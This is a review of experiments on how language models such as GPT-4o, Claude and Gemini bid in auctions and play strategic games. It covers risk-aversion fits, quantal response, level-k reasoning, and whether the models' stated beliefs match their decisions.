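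In a first-price auction, a higher bid is more likely to win but leaves less profit, so the best bid depends on how much the bidder dislikes risk. Economists usually assume constant relative risk aversion, in which a gain of x dollars has a utility of x^(1−r). A bidder with an r of 0 is indifferent to risk, while one with an r of 0.5 values a 50% chance of winning 100 dollars at only 25 dollars.

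Suppose there are N bidders, each with a private value that is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum. If every rival bids a fraction k of its value, the chance that a bid of b beats all N − 1 of them is proportional to (b/k)^(N−1). A bidder with value v therefore chooses b to maximise

$$\left(\frac{b}{k}\right)^{N-1}(v-b)^{1-r}$$

At the maximum, (N − 1)(v − b) equals (1 − r)b, which gives

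$$b = \frac{N-1}{N-r}\,v$$

With five bidders, someone indifferent to risk bids 80 percent of the item's value, and someone with an r of 0.5 bids 89 percent. For an item worth 60 dollars, those bids are 48 and about 53 dollars. Neither bid depends on the fraction k, so a bidder doesn't need to know exactly how far below their values the rivals bid.

Estimates of people's risk aversion typically fall between 0.3 and 0.7, according to *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (2025). With five bidders, that range implies bids of 85 to 93 percent of value. But a high bid can also come from a mistake. A risk-neutral bidder who bids as if it had eight rivals instead of four would bid 89 percent of value.

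Risk aversion does not change the optimal bid in a second-price auction with private values. Bidding one's value is a dominant strategy for anyone who prefers more money to less, because a lower bid can only make them miss a profitable win.

The argument rules out any attitude to risk as a reason for bidding below value, but it doesn't cover bidders who care about their rivals' payoffs, such as an altruist who lets a rival have the item for free.

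### From GPT-4 to five models

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, first ran these auctions with OpenAI's GPT-4 models. Three copies bid against one another for 15 rounds, with values between 0 and 99 dollars. In first-price auctions, the models bid more than the formula gives for r = 0. The researchers suggested that the models might be risk averse, as people seem to be.

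The second-price bids don't fit that explanation. The models bid below their value 66 percent of the time, exactly their value 22 percent, and above it 12 percent. In an earlier experiment, people bid above their value 67 percent of the time and exactly their value 27 percent. The researchers suggested that the models' low bids were due to unusually strong loss aversion. However, a bidder who bids its exact value can't lose money, because the price never exceeds the winner's bid, so loss aversion is no reason to bid less.

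About 18 percent of the first-price bids were also plain errors, because they were at or above the bidder's value and could not make a profit.

In a September 2026 revision, Shah, Zhu and colleagues extended the experiments to five models and seven auction formats and concluded that the models do not replicate human bidding. They measured the average distance between actual bids and the theoretical bids b*, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid:

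$$\text{scaled deviation} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average of } |b-b^*|}{\text{average of } b^*}$$

If theoretical bids average 33 dollars, a score of 27 percent means that bids miss by about 9 dollars on average.

Besides the two private-value auctions, the formats include three in which bidders' values are related but each bidder still knows its own. One is a sealed second-price auction. The other two are clock auctions, in which the price rises and bidders drop out until one remains. Bidders see when others drop out in the open version but not in the closed one.

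In the last two formats, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only a noisy estimate of its value. If an item is worth 100 dollars and the estimates are 90, 100 and 110, the bidder with the estimate of 110 is likely to win and may pay more than it is worth, which economists call the winner's curse. These two formats have a different theoretical benchmark from the others, so their scores are comparable only with each other.

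| Format | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, private values | 24.8% | 27.6% | 24.1% | 27.1% | 0.1% | 38.2% |
| Second-price, private values | 5.6% | 8.7% | 9.7% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 54.9% |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3% | 10.7% | 9.6% | 8.0% | 1.4% | 53% |
| Open clock, related values | 3.5% | 0.8% | 5.7% | too few bids | no bids | too few bids |
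| Closed clock, related values | 5.8% | 0.5% | too few bids | 1.3% | no bids | too few bids |
| First-price, common value | 47.6% | 60.0% | 54.1% | 59.5% | 30.2% | 53.7% |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2% | 40.6% | 27.2% | 30.9% | 14.8% | 32.3% |

GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model of the five, bid almost exactly what theory prescribes when values were private. It has no scores for the clock auctions because it stated the best strategy but did not go through the procedure price by price.

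The three large models without extended reasoning (GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini) mostly bid too much in first-price auctions. In second-price auctions, GPT-4o underbid by an average of 12 percent of the mean theoretical bid and Gemini by 5 percent, while Claude overbid by 2 percent. In these auctions, 28 percent of GPT-4o's and Claude's bids were within 2 percent of the item's value, compared with 62 percent of Gemini's.

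These models' errors often differ from people's in size and direction, but wherever there are enough bids to compare, the order of difficulty is the same. Errors are larger in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, and larger in sealed-bid auctions than in clock auctions. The exceptions are in the two private-value auctions, where Llama-3-8B, the small model, reverses the order and GPT-5-mini's errors are too small to rank.

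Language models, like people, deviate more from the equilibrium bid in first-price auctions than in second-price auctions, but this is weaker evidence of human-like difficulty than it seems. A program that always bids 88 percent of its value would show the same pattern, deviating by 32 percent in a first-price auction with three bidders and by 12 percent in a second-price auction, even though it follows the same rule in both.

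The human scores may also be inaccurate, because Shah, Zhu and colleagues reconstructed them from published summaries. The first-price score of 24.8 percent is almost exactly what five people would get by bidding their full values, which would earn them nothing. People who followed the formula with an r of 0.5 would score only 11 percent. That is still above the second-price score, so the order would stay the same, but the gap may be much smaller than the table shows.

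### What a fitted risk attitude absorbs

*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) reports average bids under three payment rules, which allow a direct check of a fitted risk attitude. With three bidders, the first-price formula gives r = 3 − 2/(b/v). The table shows each model's average bid as a share of its value and the r implied by its first-price bids. The averages pool several wordings of the rules.

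| Model | First-price bid | Implied r | Second-price bid | Third-price bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 0.56 | 88% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88% | 0.73 | 93% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 0.65 | 82% | 75% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98% | 0.96 | 107% | 107% |

No level of risk aversion can explain how GPT-4o and Gemma bid in both types of auction. Taken alone, their first-price bids suggest ordinary human risk aversion, with both estimates of r between 0.3 and 0.7. But any r predicts second-price bids of exactly 100 percent of the item's value, and the models bid 88 and 82 percent.

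GPT-4o's bids are worse in the third-price auction. The highest bidder pays only the third-highest bid, so it makes sense to bid above one's value. With three bidders, the risk-neutral equilibrium bid is twice the value. Bidding below value only gives up profitable wins, but GPT-4o bid the same share of its value as in the second-price auction.

The short plans that each model wrote before bidding suggest why. The most common plan in second-price auctions was to bid slightly below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if the winner pays its own bid. GPT-4o wrote that it would bid below its value in 66 percent of first-price plans, 68 percent of second-price plans and 60 percent of third-price plans.

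These mistakes were usually already in the plan, rather than random slips between plan and bid. When a plan named a dollar amount, that amount correlated with the actual bid at 0.97 to 0.99 for all four models.

Subtracting the second-price error doesn't recover GPT-4o's true risk attitude. If GPT-4o takes 12 percent off every bid for reasons unrelated to risk, its first-price bid would otherwise have been 93 percent of value, and its r would be 0.85 instead of 0.56. If it just follows a rule of bidding a little below value, its first-price bids contain no information about r. Changing the number of bidders would help distinguish these explanations. If r is 0.56, GPT-4o's first-price bid should rise from 82 percent of value with three bidders to 95 percent with ten, whereas under a fixed rule it should stay the same.

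### Instructed risk attitudes

Zhu and colleagues also gave the four models risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking personas and had them bid in second-price auctions for items worth up to 49 dollars. For a coin toss that yields 10 dollars or nothing, the risk-averse persona would pay 4 dollars, the risk-neutral one 5, and the risk-seeking one 6. Risk attitude should not affect bids in a second-price auction.

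On average, the models bid $2.67 below value without a persona, $1.82 below with the risk-neutral persona, and $4.71 below with the risk-averse persona. The average absolute difference between bid and value with the risk-averse persona was also $4.71, so practically none of those bids can have been above value.

The risk-seeking persona led Claude 3.5 Haiku to bid $8.40 above value on average. But the average gap between bid and value across all four models rose only from $3.20 to $3.49, so the other three must have bid closer to their values. They had been bidding too low, and the instruction to take risks happened to raise their bids toward value, which is why accurate bids don't show that a model understands the auction.

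The models seem to have treated "risk averse" as "bid less", but risk aversion should raise bids in a first-price auction. The coin toss corresponds to an r of about 0.24, which should raise the bid from 67 to 73 percent of value when there are three bidders. Running the same persona under both rules would show whether a model computes how its risk attitude should change its bid or just associates caution with low numbers.

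All four models' errors grew under the risk-averse persona. A stricter statistical test, which treats each model as a single observation, did not confirm the effect, but it can detect very little with only four models.

The same thing happened outside auctions when Zhu and colleagues had models rank four schools under an admissions procedure in which students can never gain by misstating their preferences. The share of school pairs that models put in the wrong order rose from 4.2 percent to about 18.8 percent with the risk-averse persona. The risk-neutral and risk-seeking personas also made the rankings worse, but by less.

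A persona can therefore greatly change a model's moves without giving it the preference the persona describes. Fitting r to the bids of a model with a "risk-averse" persona would measure its response to that phrase, and the result may not apply to other auctions.

### The same payoffs with simpler choices

If low bids came from preferences, describing the same payoffs more clearly should not change the bids. Zhu and colleagues tested this by replacing the sealed second-price bid with a closed clock, in which a bidder decides at each price whether to stay or leave. The best strategy is to stay until the price reaches the item's value. At any lower price, leaving earns nothing, while staying can't lose money if the bidder plans to leave once the price reaches that value. The bidder can see this without imagining every possible combination of rival bids.

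| Model | Average sealed bid, relative to value | Average exit price, relative to value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

A clock auction doesn't show how high the winner would have gone, so its figures cover only losing bidders. With three bidders, the losers' values average three quarters of the average for all bidders, so a model that always bid the same percentage below its value would appear to improve by a quarter. That could explain all of Gemini's gain, but it cannot explain the far larger gains of GPT-4o and Gemma.

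Adding text to the sealed auction also reduced the average miss. Text describing the two possible outcomes, winning and paying the second-highest bid or losing and paying nothing, reduced it from 3.20 to 1.29 dollars. Text explaining that a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not the price reduced it to 1.95 dollars.

None of the 600 plans that models wrote after reading the second explanation repeated its point. When Zhu and colleagues instead asked models to consider the worst case for each bid, the share of plans that discussed worst cases rose from 2 to 43 percent, but the bids did not detectably improve. A model's account of its reasoning is therefore an unreliable sign of whether an explanation has helped, and presumably also of the preferences behind its bids.

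Describing a sealed auction as a clock auction, without running one, had less consistent effects. Shah, Zhu and colleagues found that this cut GPT-4o's scaled deviation from 11.8 to 6.2 percent. Claude's fell only from 8.1 to 7.1 percent, and its small average overbid became a small underbid. Gemini's rose from 5.0 to 9.3 percent. The researchers note that Gemini was already close to truthful and had little to gain, which could explain why it didn't improve but not why its deviation almost doubled.

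The rule for ending an auction also affected bidding. In a simulated online auction modelled on eBay, the eventual winner made its decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions with a fixed deadline, but in only 2 of 30 where late bids would extend the auction. People show the same pattern. The item's values were the same under both rules, so a forecast based only on those values would not have predicted the change.

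### Newer models

Most of these errors come from models released in 2024 and early 2025. Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In second-price auctions, these models' bids differed from their values by an average of 3 cents, an error too small for simpler descriptions to reduce. In 55 percent of its plans, GPT-5 gave a formal argument that bidding its value was the best strategy.

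Two of the newer models bid less accurately under one description of the auction, which called the highest rival bid the bidder's "price to win" and never mentioned a second-highest bid, though the payoffs were the same. Claude Sonnet 5 went from bidding exactly its value to missing it by an average of $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's average miss rose from $0.12 to $2.24. The description affected neither GPT-5 model.

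In 145 of its plans, most of them written for this description, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction and bid two thirds of its value, but it was playing a different game. Fitting a utility function to those bids would misrepresent this mistake as a very strange preference.

Common-value auctions remain difficult for at least one newer model. GPT-5-mini's scaled deviation was 30.2 percent under the first-price rule and 14.8 percent under the second-price rule. Risk aversion can't explain bids so high that they lose money on average, since a risk-averse bidder would rather bid nothing and be certain of breaking even.

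GPT-5-mini's nearly perfect first-price bids with private values imply an r of about 0, but they may not reflect the model's own attitude to risk. The model was instructed to place a bid that "maximizes your expected profit", which is what a risk-neutral bidder does. A model that is cautious by default but follows instructions well would have bid the same. As models get better at auctions, experiments with this instruction will therefore reveal less about their own risk attitudes.

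### Setting a reserve price

A seller's risk attitude should affect the reserve price they set, which is the lowest price at which the item can be sold. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the reserve if only one bid is above it, and the second-highest bid if two or more are. If no bid is above the reserve, the seller earns nothing. A higher reserve can bring in more money but makes a sale less likely. *Identification and Estimation of Seller Risk Aversion in Ascending Auctions* (2025) proves that the best reserve falls as the seller becomes more risk averse.

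In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet set reserve prices between 0 and 100 against simulated bidders. Each model played as 40 sellers for 60 rounds, using the demographic profiles of real participants in an earlier experiment. Average reserves were 16.1 for GPT-4o, 18.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 23.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 27.3 for people.

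These numbers look like risk aversion. The experiment has two value distributions. For the one in which low values are much more common than high ones, the best reserve price is 42 for a risk-neutral seller and 22 for a seller with an r of 0.5. Both figures are higher for the other distribution.

The best reserve doesn't depend on the number of bidders. Raising it slightly changes the result only when exactly one bidder is above it, and adding bidders changes the chances of a gain and of a lost sale in the same proportion. GPT-4o set an average reserve of about 2 with one bidder, and all three models averaged between 20 and 26 with four or more. Under the lower-valued distribution, a reserve of 2 implies an r of nearly 0.9, while reserves of 20 to 26 imply an r of 0.4 to 0.5. GPT-4o's low reserves therefore can't come from a fixed attitude to risk. People made a similar mistake, raising their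 reserves to nearly 40 with ten bidders.

Feng and colleagues then told the models to be risk-seeking or risk-averse. Risk-seeking instructions raised reserves, as theory predicts, but risk-averse instructions changed them little. The researchers conclude that the models are conservative by default.

That may be so, but the instructions referred to higher-risk and lower-risk reserve prices, so the models only had to recognise that a high reserve is riskier, without working out what a risk attitude implies for the auction. This matters because the models also adjusted their second-price bids when told about risk, although they had a good reason to adjust only the reserve price.

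### Predicting bids from a measured risk attitude

No published test appears to measure a language model's risk attitude outside an auction and use it to predict the model's bids. Buchanan and Foster found risk aversion in the portfolio choices of all twelve models they tested, but did not have them bid in auctions. Of the models in the auction experiments, only GPT-4o is clearly among the twelve. Shah, Zhu and colleagues gave every bidder the same objective and say that future experiments could vary risk attitudes.

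The portfolio estimates would be hard to use directly, because they describe preferences over percentage returns, while the bidding formula needs preferences over dollars. A price list in dollars would work better. A model that values an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing at between 30 and 40 dollars has a risk-aversion coefficient r between 0.24 and 0.42. In a first-price auction against one rival, the formula predicts that it will bid 57 to 63 percent of the item's value to it, compared with 50 percent for a risk-neutral bidder. Against nine rivals, the prediction is 92 to 94 percent, compared with 90 percent. Auctions with few bidders therefore give the clearest test.

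The prompt would have to leave out any instruction to maximise expected profit, because that instruction would replace the risk attitude being tested. The same model should also bid in second-price auctions. If it bids well below its value in those auctions, its first-price bids may reflect the same error, and even a correct forecast of its first-price bids would be weak evidence that the measured risk attitude carried over to its bidding.

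## Noise, limited reasoning and beliefs about opponents

Bids below value and costly delays in bargaining may come from random errors, from reasoning only a few steps ahead, or from wrong expectations about the opponent. Abels and colleagues fitted noise and planning terms that allow for some of these causes, but only against a partner whose strategy the prompt disclosed.

### Errors that depend on what they cost

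The logit choice rule describes one player choosing between options with known utilities. In a game, the value of a move depends on what the other player does, and the other player makes errors too. Quantal response equilibrium, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, applies the rule to all players at once:

$$\sigma_i(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda v_i(a,\,\sigma_{-i})}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda v_i(b,\,\sigma_{-i})}}$$

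Here σ_i(a) is the probability that player i makes move a, and v_i is that move's expected payoff given how the others play, errors included. The equation must hold for all players at once. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) notes that a solution exists at any precision.

Suppose a row player chooses Up or Down while a column player chooses Left or Right. The row player wins 4 dollars if the result is Up and Left, and 1 dollar if it is Down and Right. The column player wins 1 dollar in the other two cases.

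| Precision | Row player chooses Up | Column player chooses Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 72% | 39% |
| 5 | 63% | 22% |
| Equilibrium without errors | 50% | 20% |

Without errors, the 4-dollar prize does not change how often the row player chooses Up, because the column player could exploit any mix other than 50/50. With errors, the prize makes the row player choose Up more often. Noise therefore changes the average move as well as adding variation around it.

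This can badly distort an inferred utility. A researcher who sees the play at a precision of 1 and assumes that nobody makes errors will conclude that the row player is indifferent between its moves, because it mixes them. The column player chooses Left 39 percent of the time, so indifference would mean that the 4-dollar prize is worth only about 1.56 dollars to the row player. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021) describes how to solve the quantal response equation for an unknown payoff instead, which gives the correct 4 dollars here. This works only if the researcher uses the right precision, since assuming a precision of 2 would give a prize of 2.8 dollars.

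Under quantal response, players make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. At a precision of 0.5, a player picks the worse of two moves 38 percent of the time when the mistake costs 1 dollar, and less than 1 percent of the time when it costs 10 dollars. With uniform lapses, a player who chooses at random in 10 percent of decisions picks the worse of two moves 5 percent of the time, however much the mistake costs. Changing the cost of a mistake while keeping the rest of the game the same can therefore distinguish quantal response from uniform lapses.

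The fitted precision also depends on the sampling temperature and the payoff units. A low value therefore does not necessarily mean that the model is careless, and precisions from different experiments are hard to compare.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, tested whether quantal response predicts play in a bluffing game. Each player receives a private number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least that high, and decides which of the opponent's claims to challenge. Fitted precisions ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o mini. However, a baseline in which each model bluffs at its own fixed rate predicted held-out choices at least as well as every version of quantal response or equilibrium they tried. The fitted precisions are weak evidence that payoffs drove the bluffing, especially because the utilities used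 to fit them did not match the game's payoffs.

A weakness of the fixed rates is that they can depend on the prompt. Claude Haiku bluffed with low numbers about 59 percent of the time under each of three descriptions of the game. GPT-4o mini did so 8 percent of the time under the original description and 65 to 67 percent under the other two. Only the original used the word "bluff", which may have reduced its bluffing, but the other two also displayed the permitted claims more prominently, which could also explain the difference.

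The same audit includes a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. The fitted precision was zero or nearly zero for every model with usable data. A precision of zero implies random play, yet the models cooperated in about nine rounds out of ten. The utilities used in the fit favoured defection in most rounds, and any positive precision makes the higher-utility option more likely. A precision near zero can therefore indicate that the researcher has the wrong utility function rather than that the player is noisy.

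Some apparent errors came from the experimenters' software. Pechon-Elkins and Chun limited answers to 1,024 tokens, and Kimi K2 often used them all on hidden reasoning and returned no answer. The software filled in a default move, which accounted for 99.5 percent of Kimi K2's recorded moves in the bluffing game. In an auction the default was the equilibrium bid, so a model that had mostly failed to answer appeared to bid expertly. The two researchers found these problems by checking their first release against the raw transcripts, and withdrew several of its conclusions.

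Quantal response equilibrium also assumes that the players' errors are independent. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) drops that assumption. In two-by-two games between AI models, with 201,600 decisions by six GPT-5 models, the correlated version fitted better overall than the standard one. The standard version did better in human–AI games that the researchers constructed so that the two sides' moves were independent. The better fit for AI models is not strong evidence that they coordinate, because the most flexible form of the correlated version has four adjustable parameters, and three numbers are enough to describe how often each of a game's four outcomes occurs.

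### How many steps ahead

Level-k models assume limited depth of reasoning instead of random error. A level-0 player does not think about the other players. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level-1 players, and so on.

In the standard test, everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 guesses average 50. Each higher level assumes the others are one level below it, so a level-1 player guesses 33, a level-2 player 22, and a level-3 player 15. Repeating this reasoning forever leads to the equilibrium guess of 0. In cognitive hierarchy models, players instead expect a mixture of all the lower levels. If a level-2 player thinks 40 percent of the others are at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1, it expects an average of 40 and guesses 27. Clusters of guesses near 33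 and 22 would be evidence of limited reasoning depth, whereas payoff-sensitive errors should produce a smoother spread. People's first guesses average about 37 and spread over several levels.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on this game. Each model's guesses concentrated at one or two points. Raising the temperature spread the guesses around the same level but didn't produce the mixture of levels seen in people. Teo concludes that larger models reason at higher levels, but the 3-billion and 32-billion models did not fit the pattern, so the conclusion rests on the other four. Four numbers in random order would run from highest to lowest one time in 24, and these four models' guesses did so at three of the five temperatures.

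The 32-billion-parameter model guessed 44.4 at every temperature. On the usual scale, this falls between level 0 and level 1. But 44.4 is also two thirds of two thirds of 100, so the model may have taken two steps from a starting point of 100. The same guess can therefore be below level 1 or at level 2, depending on what the researcher assumes about level 0. The 3-billion-parameter model's guess depended on how heavily Teo had compressed its weights. It was about 0.9 with 4-bit weights, 44.5 with 8-bit and 39.2 with 16-bit.

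Teo also had the models play ten rounds of a public goods game. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' usually stayed flat or rose. The 32-billion model gave more when the game had no fixed end, but it rarely gave less in a round that the prompt announced as the last. Teo describes the models as "static" level-k players that recall a level for each type of game and do not update it. The results suggest that the models fail to plan ahead, but they are weak evidence about levels. Contributing nothing is a dominant strategy in each round, so a selfish player at level 1 or above would never contribute.

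In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated levels for six older language models from 15 games with small payoff tables. They fitted both kinds of model to the choices, then let the players see a record of past rounds or talk to an adviser, which was another copy of the same language model.

| Model | Level-k | Cognitive hierarchy | Level-k with past rounds | Level-k with adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
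| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.13 | 0.75 | 1.54 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.05 | 1.22 | 1.09 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.61 | 1.03 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.68 | 0.44 | 1.15 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.46 | 0.95 |

Liu and colleagues call the levels robust because their variance across opponents was always below 0.1. In the basic level-k fits, the variance was about 0.01, or a standard deviation of about 0.1, which is small compared with the differences between models. But stability across opponents doesn't establish stability across games, and the table shows large changes across prompts. For example, DeepSeek-V3 went from the lowest level to the second highest when it could see past rounds.

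The drop in estimated reasoning depth after talking to an adviser may not mean that the models reasoned less. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the games, every player from level 1 up should defect, so the fit can explain cooperation only as level-0 play or error. Liu and colleagues suspect that the conversations made the models more cooperative. If so, the estimate of reasoning depth partly reflects a change in preferences.

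### Games that can tell levels apart

In many games, a player's moves cannot show their level of reasoning, because players at different levels make the same move. Suppose two players claim items from a shared pool, and both get nothing if their claims overlap. If a level-0 player claims the hats, a level-1 player claims everything else, and a level-2 player claims the hats, just as the level-0 player did. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, therefore built four games in which different levels make different moves, up to level 9 or 10.

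In one game, each player requests between 50 and 70 points and receives them, plus a bonus of 24 for requesting exactly 2 less than the opponent or 8 for requesting exactly 1 less. A level-0 player requests 70, a level-1 player 68, a level-2 player 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10. In another game, the best replies rise and fall (20, 17, 14, 11, 18), so a model can't succeed just by subtracting the same amount at each step.

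When the prompt described the opponent's level, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek v4 Pro made exactly the right move in 71 to 93 percent of trials, depending on the model and game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41 to 54 percent, although its move was within one level of the right one at least 91 percent of the time. Its individual steps were correct, but beyond level 4 it usually stopped one step short.

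These results are hard to reconcile with a low limit on reasoning depth, at least in models that reason before answering. They don't show what level of reasoning a model uses when it is told nothing about its opponent, which we would need to know to forecast its play.

Zhang and Sarkar also hid the opponent's level and provided 30 of its past moves, generated with quantal response. Accuracy stayed at 81 to 91 percent in the points-request game but fell to at most 2.5 percent in a demand game. In the demand game, each player demands 1 to 20 points, and both get what they demand if the total is 20 or less. Otherwise, the player with the lower demand gets 80 percent of it and the other player gets nothing.

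Part of this collapse seems to come from the scoring. The researchers used the same precision in every game. By their formula, a level-1 opponent makes its best move about 96 percent of the time in the points-request game but only 41 percent of the time in the demand game, where slightly lower demands are almost as good. The scoring counts only a demand of 18 as correct against that opponent. Given how the opponent actually plays, however, 18 earns about 5.9 points on average and 15 earns about 10.5, so a model that responded sensibly to the record would fail the test.

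### Whether stated beliefs match decisions

Asking a model what it expects of its opponent improves a forecast only if the stated beliefs are the ones that guide its decisions.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical diagnosis. They asked four models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, asked them to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. Suppose a model gives two patients the same 40 percent chance of heart disease. If that probability reflects all the information the model has, the model should be no more likely to diagnose heart disease in the patient who turns out to have it than in the other. If it is more likely to, its decisions used information that the stated probability left out. The test is useful because it requires no assumption about how the model weighs a missed case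 against a false alarm.

All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test. But for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by only about 5 or 6 percent on average, compared with 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether decisions moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine combinations and clearly did not in one, and the results for the other six were inconclusive.

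Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked a different question and reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave nine models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening for kidney disease, forecasting social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet. Smolin and Wilder assumed that all 16 answers to a case depended on one hidden number, the model's degree of belief. They estimated this number from some answers and used it to predict the rest.

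For highly capable models, the predictions ordered 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases correctly, versus 50 percent for guessing. They remained accurate for kinds of questions and domains not used in the fit. In the best models, one stated probability had more than 90 percent of the predictive power of the full set of answers. Weaker models were less predictable and more sensitive to framing, and often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt called the action a bet.

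The two findings are compatible. Yamin and colleagues treated one stated number as the belief and checked whether it left out any information about the patient's actual condition, so even a small omission counted as a failure. Smolin and Wilder treated each answer as a noisy measurement of a belief and tested how well some answers predicted others. A model that holds a steady belief but reports it imprecisely could fail the first test and do well on the second.

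When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning came first. A belief elicited in one conversation may therefore differ from the one that guides play in another, even if both are sincere, which adds to the imprecision. Averaging elicited beliefs over several conversations should give a better forecast of a model's typical move, but not of its move in any particular game.

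Asking a capable model for a probability is a reasonable way to measure its beliefs about a fixed fact. Its beliefs about an opponent's next offer are harder to measure, because the offer depends on what the opponent expects the model to do. Werewolf comes closest to this case, but the question there was who held a hidden role, which doesn't depend on what any player expects.

### Recalled solutions

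In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo argues that models lack human-style limits on reasoning in well-known games. People can't do all the calculations a game requires, so they use shortcuts that make their play differ systematically from the theoretical solution. A model trained on textbooks and papers with worked solutions to these games can recall the answer without calculating it, and so avoids the human errors. In an unfamiliar game it has to calculate, and Teo expects it to make errors of a different kind. Models that reason at length are also limited, but by computing budgets and context length rather than by memory and attention, as people are.

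Some evidence fits the idea that models recall a familiar game's solution instead of working it out. Zhang and Sarkar cite an experiment in which models kept playing the usual strategy for a famous game after the researchers had changed the payoffs so that it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 tends to solve second-price auctions as if they were first-price ones, possibly because it recalls the wrong solution. But in Zhang and Sarkar's own experiment, models usually found the right reply in games with altered or new payoffs, which they could hardly have done by recall alone.

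The larger problem is that models often depart from the textbook answer even in the most famous games. GPT-4o bid below its value in second-price auctions and gave away half the money as a dictator. Teo's own review includes an experiment with one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, where the textbook answer is to defect. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 percent of them, compared with 37 percent for people.

Teo allows the baseline to be whatever theory suits the game, including level-k or quantal response. That flexibility makes the claim hard to refute, since those theories were developed to describe people's departures from equilibrium. Recall plausibly explains some moves, but a forecaster would still need to know which solution a model will recall and whether the model will follow it. Researchers could test for recall by rewording a game without changing its payoffs, then changing the payoffs while keeping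 the familiar wording. A model that relies on recall should play differently after the first change but not after the second.

### Competition and cooperation across 25 models

How well equilibrium alone predicts play depends heavily on the game. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, collecting 826,990 decisions. The models scored between 0.28 and 0.38 on an index of competitiveness and between 0.62 and 0.85 on coordination. Affonso reports that in competitive games the models came close to theoretical benchmarks, such as unpredictable play in matching pennies and truthful bids in second-price auctions.

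Similar scores don't show that the models play correctly, since all 25 could be making the same mistake. The auction experiments found sizeable bidding errors in several models of the GPT-4o generation. Still, equilibrium is a sensible first forecast for a recent model in a competitive game where theory gives a clear answer.

It predicts cooperation poorly. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and the developer explained more of the variation than model size or reasoning ability did. The models also faced different opponents, since the nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies while the others also played one another. That makes some comparisons between tiers unreliable, but it can't explain the gap between GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6. After an opponent had cooperated, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2 percent of the time and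 Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time.

Models with similar cooperation rates can also follow very different rules. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine of ten and never in the last round, as a selfish player would if it cooperated only to keep its partner cooperating. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round. Noise alone can't produce that rate, because a selfish player who makes random errors in a prisoner's dilemma cooperates at most half the time. A selfish player with limited reasoning depth defects at every level above 0. Claude may prefer to cooperate, or it may have failed to take the last round into account, which Affonso says the design can't rule out. But the margin over 50 percent is small, and the frontier models played each pairing only once.

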